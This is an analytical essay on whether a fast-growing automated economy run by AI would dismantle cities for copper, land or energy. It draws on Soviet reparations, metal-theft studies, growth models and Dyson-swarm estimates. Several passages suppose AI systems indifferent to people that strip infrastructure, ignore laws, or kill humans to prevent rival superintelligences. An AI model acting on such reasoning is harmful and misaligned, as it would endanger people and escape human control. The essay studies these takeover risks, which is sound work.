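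They wanted working machines and rails, not scrap, so S was the value of the equipment once reinstalled in the Soviet Union. But Soviet railways use a broader gauge than German ones, so workers had to move every load to different wagons at the border, and in the summer of 1945 the waiting trains formed a queue 100 kilometres long. Some of the equipment did run again, and machinery from German and Hungarian metalworks helped rebuild Soviet metallurgy, though there seems to be no reliable total for how much of the removed equipment went back into use.

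Dismantling may have been rational even though reuse was poor. In 1945 nobody knew how long Soviet control would last. A taker who may lose an asset has to add that risk to the required return, so V becomes 5/(r + h), where h is the yearly rate of loss. If the chance of losing control each year is 50%, h is about 69%, and a factory worth 100 to a secure owner is worth about 7 to the occupier. Shipping the factory home would then make sense even if only a fifth of it ever worked again, as long as transport and reassembly cost less than 13.

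The occupiers later began to keep factories running. According to a CIA report, about 130 plants became Soviet state property in September 1946 and went to Soviet corporations. The CIA's *Fulfilment of Reparations Plans During 1949* suggests that by 1949 East German factories were paying reparations out of current production, and that some had pledged extra goods for Stalin's birthday. The occupiers seem to have moved from dismantling factories to seizing them in working order as their control became more secure.

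The switch was not clean, however. The same report that lists the 130 plants describes a new wave of dismantling right after elections in October 1946, although Marshal Zhukov had announced that dismantling would end. The CIA's *Dismantling, Military Production in the Russian Zone* (1947) mentions a plant that had reopened after the surrender and was working at full capacity when it was dismantled.

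One reason may be that different officials wanted different things. At Leuna, a huge chemical works, Moscow had ordered the Soviet general manager to restart production as soon as possible. Meanwhile, a Captain Vostikov was removing the equipment the manager needed, apparently also on orders from Moscow, and the manager had no authority over him. This account comes from the CIA's *Dismantling of the Leuna Plant, Merseburg, Germany*, which is marked as unevaluated information. If it is accurate, the Soviet state bore the loss of Leuna's output, but Vostikov did not. A large group of AI agents with separate tasks could make the same mistake, with one agent stripping a substation that another needs.

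### What metal thieves do

Thieves provide a much larger sample. They can't run a railway or collect its fares, so V is zero for them and we would expect them to steal whenever S is greater than C, which includes the risk of arrest. Thefts should therefore rise when the price of metal rises.

*Criminals and the Price System* (Brabenec and Montag, 2016) tested this with Czech police records of 44,613 crimes involving nonferrous metals between 2003 and 2012. The records didn't list which metal was stolen, but in newspaper reports it was mainly copper. World markets set the price of copper, and Czech thieves and police can hardly influence it, so changes in the price work somewhat like an experiment. The study found that a 1% rise in the price eventually leads to 1 to 1.5% more thefts. Thefts adjusted quickly, and 30 to 60% of any gap between their actual level and the level expected at that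 price closed within the next month.

Czech law generally counts a theft as a crime only if the damage exceeds 5,000 crowns (about $200), so a higher copper price pushes some petty thefts into the records even if thieves behave no differently. But thefts that involve a break-in count whatever the damage, and they made up about a third of the recorded thefts. Brabenec and Montag used them to check whether the threshold explained the result, and concluded that it did not.

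Thefts on British railways show the same pattern. *Copper Cable Theft* (Sidebottom, Ashby and Johnson, 2014) tracked thefts of live cable, which carries power or signals, over 76 months. These thefts rose and fell with the copper price, and neither unemployment nor railway theft in general explained the link. Brabenec and Montag estimate that thefts in this study rose about 1% for each 1% rise in price, compared with about 3% in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Thefts also fell towards the end of the period, but the researchers couldn't tell why from the data.

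### The damage compared with the scrap

Metal thieves often destroy much more than they gain, but how much more depends on what they steal. In the Czech records, the average theft took metal worth $1,300 and did $1,600 of damage. The extreme cases involve equipment that serves many people. In the United States, thieves who took copper wire from a transformer caused a power cut and $500,000 of damage, and thefts of wire from irrigation wells led to crop losses of $10 million. An attempted theft at a substation in 2009 caused an explosion and more than $1 million of damage, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Clamping down copper theft* (2011).

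Railway figures are better than anecdotes because they cover every incident. Transport Briefing's *Rail cable theft delay minutes more than halved* (2013) reports 845 cable thefts on the British network in 2011–12, costing £18.3 million in total, and 285 in 2012–13, costing £12.8 million. The average cost per theft was about £22,000 in the first year and £45,000 in the second. An interviewee told Railway Technology that thieves may get a few hundred pounds while the cost easily runs to six figures and most often seven. The averages are well below seven figures, although they may leave out much of the cost to passengers. If a thief gets £300, the railway still loses about 70 to 150 times as much.

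Telephone companies report similar ratios. In NPR's *Thieves are targeting the world's copper. This phone company is fighting back*, AT&T staff show a pile of stolen cable that might fetch a few hundred dollars but could cost tens of thousands to replace. AT&T recorded more than 10,400 copper thefts in 2025. Thieves often also cut fibre-optic cable, because it looks like copper cable, and get nothing for it.

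USTelecom's *Protecting Critical Communications Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that 18,327 incidents of theft and vandalism in 2025 cost society $294 million to $1.47 billion. USTelecom represents telecom companies and wants tougher laws, so its estimate deserves scrutiny. The range closely matches the result of a formula in Lopez (2025), *The Real Costs of Communications Outages due to Infrastructure Theft or Vandalism*, a study USTelecom helped fund. Lopez estimates that a household values its connection at $6.25 a day and assumes that each outage lasts one day. He then multiplies the loss by 4 to 20, because people dislike losing what they already have and outages also affect anyone trying to reach them.

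Lopez acknowledges that existing research doesn't establish how large these multipliers should be. Without them, the estimated loss to the 11.8 million affected customers is about $74 million, or $4,000 per incident, before repairs. This is much less than the headline figure, but the loss per incident is still about ten times the few hundred dollars a thief would get for the cable.

### Who strips and who keeps running

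The metal in a railway cable is worth about the same to the railway company and the thief, but V is different for each. The thief can ignore the effect on trains, just as Vostikov could ignore Leuna's output. People who can't operate an asset, or who don't bear the loss when its service stops, have little reason to leave it in place.

Owners also strip their own assets once they no longer need the service. BT can spare its telephone copper because its customers are moving to fibre. AT&T would like to retire its copper lines too, since only about 3% of its customers still use them. California law requires it to keep them for customers who have no alternative. Without that law, customers rather than AT&T would bear most of the loss of service.

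An AI system that needs electricity and can run a grid is in the railway company's position with the grid, especially when a new transformer takes several years to get. The same system might have no use for a primary school or a block of flats. If it were also indifferent to the people in them, V would be zero, and the cost of getting the metal out would be its only reason to leave the wiring in place.

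A system that expected people to shut it down or take back control within about a year would value even the power station less, for the same reason an insecure occupier does. But it would also have little time to turn scrap into anything useful. Since the station earns as much in ten weeks as its metal is worth, the system would usually do better to keep it running for as long as possible.

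## How fast could demand grow, and how long would the built stock last?

The 470 million tonnes of copper in use equal about 20 years of mine output at today's rate. If demand doubled every year, that copper would last less than four years. How much cities matter as a source of metal therefore depends heavily on how fast an automated economy could grow.

### An economy that builds its own workers

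Extra factories are of little use today without people to staff them, and factories can't make people. Binder considers this the main limit on how fast physical production grows, and production now takes decades to double. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If AI systems could do human work, factories could make robot workers, and most of their output could go into more factories and robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

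Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* contrasts them with people who expect far more, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who divide such an explosion into three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which might bring average workers closer to the level of the best and raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots run factories that make more robots. With today's physical technology, the number of robots might double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Finally, the machines shrink, because small things are quicker to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so tiny machines might double at similar speeds, though the comparison is loose because animals don't have to build industrial equipment such as copper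 smelters to reproduce.

They also expect growth to speed up as production gets cheaper with experience. In the economy as a whole, output has to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed that rule and at first doubled in a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take 18 months, and the three after that would take nine months. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so something physical would have to slow the process before then.

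### The fastest rate that can last

Binder's method is easiest to see with a single kind of machine. Suppose a machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel a year or build two new machines a year, each from 5 tonnes of steel. Out of 100 machines, 50 make 500 tonnes of steel and the other 50 turn it into 100 new machines. If 10 old machines wear out that year, the total grows by 90. Any other split produces fewer new machines. If only 20 machines made steel, they would make enough for 40 new ones, and most of the other 80 would stand idle.

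A real economy has hundreds of industries that buy from each other, but the same reasoning applies. It amounts to solving

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of each industry, A gives the inputs that each uses up, D gives what each needs to replace worn-out equipment, and K gives the buildings and equipment behind each unit of output. The equation says that everything produced goes into current production, repairs or growth. It balances with a sensible mix of industries at only one growth rate g, which is the fastest rate the economy can keep up. John von Neumann worked out this kind of calculation in the 1930s.

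Binder filled in the tables with 2017 US government data covering about 400 industries, and replaced the labour in each with robots and computing. He then doubled the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, and assumed delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If the economy reinvests everything, it doubles about every 14 months with factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency, or every 9 months if they never stop. If it reinvests only half, it doubles about every 20 months. Data for other rich countries produce similar results.

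The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Even if robots and computing were both ten times as expensive and factories kept their present hours, it would still be just over two years.

These figures assume that every industry keeps its present methods, which suit an economy where human labour is expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops that assumption and estimates four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from leaving out offices, and some from returning to older methods that use more labour but less machinery, because machinery is the scarce input in an automated economy. A steel mill in 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne.

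Delays limit how much such improvements can raise growth. If new equipment takes τ years to come into service, the growth rate g satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ), where a is the rate without any delay. With a half-year delay, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year grows at 0.7, and one that could otherwise grow at 10 per year grows at only 2.7. At high growth rates, building a factory sooner helps more than making it more productive.

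### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy is like the 100 machines with the wrong split, because it makes many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change, with a planner who must keep people's consumption at its present level. Energy output, which Binder uses as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes several years to double the first time. With a half-year construction delay and half of output invested, it takes 4.3 years. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

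The amount investors put in has surprisingly little effect on how soon total output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, they use part of the economy's output to start a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13% of output every year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%, because the sector's compound growth soon makes up for the smaller investment.

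In the model, the output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, long before energy output does, and the number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million in about four years. Metal could therefore run short while the economy as a whole has barely grown.

### Doubling in weeks

It is much less certain how fast this could go with better technology. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* approaches the question through energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can produce the energy used to make them.

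Today's solar panels take about a year to pay back the energy used to make them. Much of their mass helps them survive 25 years outdoors, so Binder designed a system to last only one year, with very thin panels, storage for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. It would pay back its energy in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build the mines, smelters and factories that make it, he estimated that the system could double every 16 days. With other designs, and transport delays of up to twelve days at every step, the doubling time ranged from about ten days to a month.

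Nobody has built anything like this design, which Binder developed with the help of an AI model. It relies on unlimited robot labour and a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make at scale. It also considers only how energy limits growth, and Binder thinks it plausible that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, would hold growth back more.

A system with a capacity of 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, would need 15.9 million tonnes of copper. At that ratio, the copper in everything people have built would be enough for about 530 terawatts. An economy doubling every 16 days would grow from 18 to 530 terawatts in eleven weeks, and the next doubling would need as much copper again. Iodine and caesium would run short earlier, at around 100 terawatts on today's reserves, and salvaging cities would supply little of either.

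### What growth does to ore

As mining expands, companies have to use poorer ore. Part 1 of the series estimates the marginal grade, the grade of the poorest copper ore miners would need, for economies larger than today's. It treats nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, as still in use, so an economy twice as large would need another 800 million. The table also gives the smaller requirement based on the industry's figure of 470 million tonnes in use.

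| Size of economy | Marginal grade | Mining capital per tonne of copper | New copper needed, starting from 800 million tonnes | New copper needed, starting from 470 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | about 1.4 times today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5 billion tonnes |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 1.9 billion tonnes |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 4.2 billion tonnes |

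The difference matters most in the last row. Under the first assumption, but not the second, an economy ten times as large would need more than the 5.0 billion tonnes still in the ground on Flanagan's figures. The grades in the table are probably a little too low for the same reason. Even so, a grade of 0.15% is close to the mineralogical barrier, and Binder accepts that a smooth projection probably fails there.

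Poorer ore would hardly slow the economy before that point. Doubling or tripling the capital needed to mine metals lowers the growth rate from 0.79 per year to about 0.77, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly a week. Mining is only about 1% of output, and steel, the metal a growing industry needs most, comes from plentiful high-grade ore.

Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Replacing a year's copper production would take 11.5 million tonnes of aluminium, which would require world smelting to rise by 16%. Smelting that much would also take a lot of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, and electricity supply expands most slowly in the model.

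Scrapping cities for their copper would only slightly slow the decline in ore grade. As the economy grows from twice to five times today's size, miners extract 2.4 billion tonnes of copper and the marginal grade falls by 0.12 percentage points. If 470 million of those tonnes came from cities instead, the final grade would be about 0.27% rather than 0.25%, and miners would dig about 9% less rock for each tonne of copper.

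### How much time would the cities buy?

A simple calculation shows how long the built stock could postpone the day when copper runs out. It is a rough estimate, not a published result. Suppose demand starts at r = 23 million tonnes a year, which is what the world mines now, and doubles every T years. A supply of R million tonnes then lasts

t = T × log₂(1 + R ln 2 / rT)

years. If demand doubles every year, the 5.0 billion tonnes in the ground last 7.24 years. Adding the 470 million tonnes from cities extends this to 7.37 years, a gain of 47 days. By the time the ore ran out, the economy would be using about 3.5 billion tonnes a year, so everything people had ever wired and plumbed would keep it going for less than seven weeks.

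| Demand doubles every | All resources last | Cities add | Today's reserves last | Cities add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 217 years | 20 years | 43 years | 20 years |
| 25 years | 70 years | 2.8 years | 28 years | 8 years |
| 4 years | 21 years | 6 months | 12 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 7.2 years | 7 weeks | 4.9 years | 6.6 months |
| 1 month | 11 months | 4 days | 8.5 months | 17 days |

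The right-hand columns count only today's reserves of 980 million tonnes, which is too strict for an economy with cheap robots. The 5.0 billion tonnes may be too generous, since 3.5 billion of those are in undiscovered deposits. With only the identified 1.5 billion tonnes, cities would add 4.6 months of supply if demand doubled every year.

The seven weeks would be longer or shorter under other assumptions. If robots could recover only half of the copper in cities, cities would add about three and a half weeks. Including the 150 million tonnes that the industry believes is in landfills would raise the seven weeks to two months. If ore minerals in the continents hold at least 10 billion tonnes of copper, as Skinner's estimate implies, and a system could reach 10 billion, cities would add 24 days.

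Accelerating growth shrinks the gain further. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, as in the example based on Davidson and Hadshar's figures, it has fallen to about six weeks by the time the ore runs out, and the copper in cities then lasts about twelve days.

The result for steel is similar. Again at one doubling a year, the 40 billion tonnes of steel in use would make the 260 billion tonnes of iron in known resources last two and a half months longer. For aluminium, the gain is between a month and six weeks.

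A system planning for decades of growth would therefore have little reason to design its industry around scrap from cities. If it placed no value on the people using the built stock, it could still collect the scrap when that took little effort, since this would add seven weeks' supply.

### The first few years

The calculation leaves out the years it takes to open a mine. The metal in a cable is already mined and refined, so if demand rose suddenly, cities might matter far more as a source of metal in the first few years than over the whole period of growth.

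A speaker on the business podcast Suits and Boots estimated that new supply takes two to five years, even when it comes from known reserves and the expansion of existing mines. An investor interviewed in *Lithium, Copper, Silver and other metals go ballistic* (2026) expected high prices to last two to four years before supply caught up, partly because copper users would switch to aluminium. These estimates are rules of thumb from people who trade in metals, but they agree fairly well. Opening a mine on a newly discovered deposit takes longer, often more than ten years.

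Recent copper figures are consistent with this, but only weak evidence for it. The US copper price averaged a record $4.80 per pound in 2025, 14% more than the year before, yet world mine production stayed at 23 million tonnes. Analysts attribute the rise mainly to uncertainty about US tariffs, and the London price rose by only about 6%, so mining companies had no strong reason to open new mines.

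During a long boom, lithium production grew from 6,100 tonnes in 1994, excluding the United States, to 290,000 tonnes worldwide in 2025, according to USGS. It doubled about every five and a half years. Production of rare earths, which are used in strong magnets, doubled about every twelve years. Both rates are far slower than doubling every year, though neither industry was trying to grow as fast as physically possible.

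Suppose copper mines produce 23 million tonnes a year until new ones open, while demand keeps growing. The table gives the total shortfall, in millions of tonnes, by the time the new mines open.

| Demand doubles every | New mines open after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54 | 163 | 914 |
| 2 years | 20 | 52 | 194 |
| 4 years | 9 | 22 | 68 |

If demand doubles every year and new ore takes three years to arrive, the shortfall equals about a third of all the copper in use. If ore takes five years, the shortfall is nearly twice all the copper in use, so growth would have to slow even if cities were dismantled for their copper. The strongest argument for dismantling infrastructure is that new ore could arrive too slowly even if it were plentiful.

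The case is weaker because discarded copper could cover the smaller shortfalls without anyone's working equipment being taken. With a four-year doubling time and a three-year wait, the shortfall is 22 million tonnes, about equal to three years of the discarded copper that the industry can't trace. Americans alone have left some 34 million tonnes in old cables, stockpiles and rubbish. Landfill copper could in principle cover most of the 163 million tonnes as well, although someone would have to dig it out and separate it from other waste.

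Stripping buildings would also take robots when they are scarcest. At 2.5 kilograms an hour, a rate that would suit a house, a robot working nonstop would recover 22 tonnes a year, so recovering 163 million tonnes would take about 7.4 million robot-years. If the robot population doubled every year and reached 20 million after four years, it would provide about 13 million robot-years in the first three. Pulling out wires would take more than half of all robot work in those three years, work that could otherwise go into building factories.

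Much of the delay in opening mines may also have non-physical causes. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, although most factories take a year or two, and Part 3 of Binder's series excludes time spent on regulation. A system that could ignore permits and run construction crews day and night would probably open mines sooner than the podcasts suggest. Ignoring the law would also make it easier to take copper from cities.

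The grid would be the worst place to make up the shortfall, because new transformers and high-voltage cable take two to five years to arrive, according to The MOST Important Thing, an investment podcast. Unoccupied buildings and disused networks would be much better sources for a system that needed to act quickly.

### What could hold growth back?

All of this depends on growth that no economy has ever had. A common doubt is whether chip production could keep up, because every robot needs computing and the industry that makes the most advanced chips is complicated and takes years to expand. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied to a reader that chip-making accounts for only a small share of the physical capital in his model, and that more investment can compensate for longer lead times. He also admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside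 a larger sector. He agreed that chips could slow growth considerably for a while if AI labour needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes.

A shortage of chips would ease the pressure on copper, and would give a system one more reason to keep existing data centres running.

Oil is a firmer limit. People have already extracted about half of what they can recover, leaving some 1,500 billion barrels. Part 1 of the series estimates that building a second economy of today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that growing to five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal and gas can replace much of the oil, and companies already make liquid fuel from both, but burning enough of them would badly damage the climate. An economy that used solar and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. The slower growth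 would delay the exhaustion of copper, but the switch to electricity would increase the copper needed for each unit of energy, since electricity travels through wires.

One reader of the series calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy, but this would matter only in a distant future, after miners had used up the ores. Gold is also the one metal whose existing stock exceeds its reserves. People hold roughly 210,000 tonnes, compared with about 60,000 tonnes in reserves. If demand doubled every year, the existing gold would postpone a shortage by about two years instead of weeks. But most of it is in jewellery and bank vaults, so a system short of gold would have reason to take it from central banks rather than dismantle a city.

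Governments could forbid the growth, but Binder expects regulation only to slow it, because the profits would be enormous and a factory can move to whichever state allows it. That argument is weaker for mining, because deposits can't move. Chile, Congo and Peru produce nearly half of the world's copper. If they refused to let mines expand, copper would become scarcer early on, and scrap in the countries that allowed the robots would become more attractive.

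The economists Jones and Tonetti have a more basic objection, that automation may never be complete enough. They argue that the tasks in an economy are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. If machines can wire a thousand houses a day but a human inspector can approve only ten, builders finish ten. In their model, which they fitted to historical data, automation does speed up growth, but very slowly. An earlier draft of their paper found that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. At that pace, copper demand would come nowhere near doubling every year. The copper in cities would still equal years of supply, but there would be no urgent need to collect it.

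Binder answers that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This assumes that enough people can do those tasks and that the tasks don't get harder as the economy grows. The two sides disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the arithmetic. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the gradual automation of the past. Binder starts from the point where machines can do nearly everything, though he acknowledges that the standard forecast may be right that this won't happen.

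If output doubled every year and copper use grew in step, the economy would reach twenty times today's output in 4.3 years and use about 630 million tonnes of copper along the way, which is less than today's reserves. Even if growth stopped there, the economy would need 460 million tonnes a year, and all the copper in the world's cities would last about a year.

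## Could land, sunlight and waste heat matter more than metal?

An economy twenty times the size of today's would probably use many times as much energy. Power plants and solar farms take up land, and nearly all the energy they supply ends up as heat. So even if an AI system had no use for a city's copper or steel and left its buildings alone, it could displace the residents by covering the farmland that feeds them or by making the city too hot to live in.

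### How much land would solar power take?

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. If a solar farm yields 20 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over nights, winters and the gaps between panels, supplying all that energy would take about 1 million square kilometres, or 0.7% of the world's land. Saxena, Brown and colleagues, in *Advanced photovoltaic technology can reduce land requirements and climate impact*, estimate that meeting the demand projected for 2085 would take 0.5 to 1.2%, about the area of all today's cities.

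| Energy use | Land for panels (million km²) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 0.7% |
| 10 times | 10 | 7% |
| 20 times | 21 | 14% |
| 50 times | 51 | 34% |
| 100 times | 103 | 69% |
| 145 times | 149 | 100% |

Very little of this land has buildings on it. The Joint Research Centre's *World's constructed areas expanding twice as fast as the population since 1975* (2025) gives 63 square metres of built-up land per person. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 0.5 million square kilometres, or 0.35% of all land. Roads, ports and runways probably add to this area, since "built-up" usually means land under roofs, as in the OECD's *Built-up area* indicator.

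Clearing every built-up area and covering it with solar panels would give an AI system about 10 terawatts. That is half of today's energy use, but only 2.5% of the energy used by an economy twenty times as demanding. The system could also put panels on roofs without demolishing anything. Cities are therefore about as poor a source of land as they are of metal, and a system would have little reason to clear them until it had used nearly everything else.

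Farmland is more at risk, because solar panels supplying fifty times today's energy use would need slightly more land than crops and pasture now occupy, which is about 48 million square kilometres. Deserts could hold the panels for the first tenfold increase, since the Sahara alone covers 9 million square kilometres. But a system trying to expand quickly might build near existing grids and factories, where much of the land is farmed. More efficient panels would reduce the area needed, and nuclear power would need hardly any land but would release more heat.

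### From watts to degrees

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the effect of this heat from a simple balance. The Earth's surface warms until it loses as much energy as it receives:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. It is divided by four to average it over the whole globe, because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light. A is the share of sunlight reflected to space, about 0.3. Q is the heat that machines release per square metre of the Earth's surface. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and τ accounts for the atmosphere sending some of the heat back down.

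With no machines, the surface absorbs 238 watts per square metre and is at about 288 kelvin (15°C). Dividing the balance with machines by the balance without them cancels τ and σ and gives T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼.

Today's 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, come to 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity already add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much. An AI economy that ran on coal would severely damage the climate long before its waste heat mattered. The table shows what happens with carbon-free energy that still releases new heat, such as nuclear power.

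| Warming | Heat released (watts per m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Multiple with climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 3.3 | 80 | 30 |
| 6°C | 20 | 510 | 200 |
| 12°C | 42 | 1,050 | 400 |
| 42°C | 172 | 4,300 | – |

The last column is a rough correction, because the simple balance ignores that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists usually expect it to cause about 3°C of warming, so the column assumes 0.75°C per watt per square metre. Balbi and Lingam also regard their formula as an underestimate.

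The warming thresholds come from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At 10 to 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C of warming, the planet would start to lose its oceans to space.

Heat alone would therefore endanger people once energy use reached between 200 and 1,000 times today's level. At 2% growth a year, the average since industrialisation began, a 500-fold increase takes more than 300 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take nine years, about two more than copper ore would last in the same economy. The oceans would delay reaching the 6°C threshold by about a year and a half if their top 100 metres absorbed the heat.

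An AI system could replace scarce copper with aluminium, but it would have fewer ways to deal with excess heat. It could raise the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects from 30% to 36%, which would offset 20 watts of heating per square metre. But it might have no reason to do this, because data centres can be made to work in air too hot for people.

Solar power adds less new heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) goes further and calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe". That is roughly true of panels on dark ground or on the sea, but pale desert sand may reflect 35 to 40% of sunlight, while a panel reflects 5 to 10%. If the panel turns 20% of the light into electricity, the Earth absorbs about 1.5 extra units of heat for every unit of electricity. Even so, a solar economy at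 20 watts per square metre would run out of land before its energy use reached 200 times today's.

### Leaving the Earth

An AI system could avoid both limits by building in space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Radiators make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost, so cooling is easier than people often assume.

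The main obstacle to orbital data centres is the cost of launching them. They would cost about as much as those on Earth if launching a kilogram cost around $100, compared with $1,500 today. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, so Forethought assumes that each data centre loses about 9% of its computing power a year. It expects little computing in orbit before 2030, but thinks space could take most new capacity during the 2030s. These forecasts assume no transformative AI, which might bring launch costs down sooner.

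Orbital data centres would relieve the pressure on land and power grids. But the factories that make the chips and rockets would still be on Earth, at least at first, so farmland and the climate could still be at risk even if space were a better place for computers.

On a much larger scale, a system could surround the Sun with a swarm of orbiting collectors, often called a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how to build one out of Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use the power to mine the planet, launch the material and turn half of it into mirrors, which supply power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, assuming that each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit and that a third of the collected energy reaches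 the mining machines.

Most of the mass leaves in the last four of those years, and processing takes another five. People would therefore hardly notice a change for decades, and then the Earth would lose most of its sunlight in the last few years of construction. If the number of collectors doubled every year, sunlight would fall from 1% below normal to almost nothing in less than seven years. If none of the swarm's heat reached the Earth, an 8% loss of sunlight would cool it by about 6°C, roughly to the level of the last ice age.

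Some of the swarm's waste heat would probably reach the Earth. Collectors have to release the energy they absorb, mostly as infrared, unless they store it or send it elsewhere. Soares expects a swarm to freeze the Earth, but the swarm could overheat it instead, depending on where the heat goes. Plants would die either way, because they can't live on infrared.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit doesn't block the Earth's sunlight, but it radiates heat towards the planet. According to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*, the physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated that a complete swarm close to the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms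 of silicon, about five times the mass of the Earth's entire crust, so its builder would have to take planets apart, and the material in cities would add very little to the supply.

### What would a gap for the Earth cost?

A swarm inside the Earth's orbit could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the planet. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates that this would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The Earth intercepts light as a disc of radius R at distance d from the Sun, so it receives πR²/(4πd²) of the total. With R at 6,370 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

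The gap would have to be larger if the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole face. At Mercury's distance, the light bound for the Earth passes through a circle that covers about 14 millionths of the swarm, but most of the sunlight passing through that circle misses the Earth. Unless a second layer of collectors caught the rest, the swarm would lose about 30,000 times as much sunlight as Yudkowsky's figure, though still only 0.0014% of the Sun's output.

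The gap would also have to follow the Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, and that the swarm would have to aim its infrared carefully. It concludes that sparing the Earth is probably possible but takes effort. A thin collector could perhaps just turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Sun and the Earth.

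### Why might a system refuse to pay so little?

Yudkowsky was answering people who say that AI systems will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares what the systems would give up by doing so to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he would have to want to, and we can infer almost nothing about that from his wealth. On the larger estimate of the gap, the equivalent sum would be about $2.3 million.

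The companion page makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could easily keep such a pile in your house, but you almost certainly don't, because you have no reason to. The page also estimates that keeping 8 billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each. That covers only the energy in their food. Today's civilisation uses about 25 times as much, so a system that left people 800 gigawatts might keep them alive without keeping their cities running.

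People might not be able to buy the sunlight they need, even if they could trade with AI systems. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, one country works 26 hours and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they work 25 and 45. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

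The argument against sparing the Earth also assumes that the system wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to train AI systems to pursue hard problems persistently, because persistent systems are more profitable. If one system were content with a small solar panel in the woods, its developer would call it a failure and build another. This gives some reason to expect persistence, but a system can work persistently on the tasks it is given without wanting nearly all the sunlight.

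In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds a reason unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and the first may find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the system had available.

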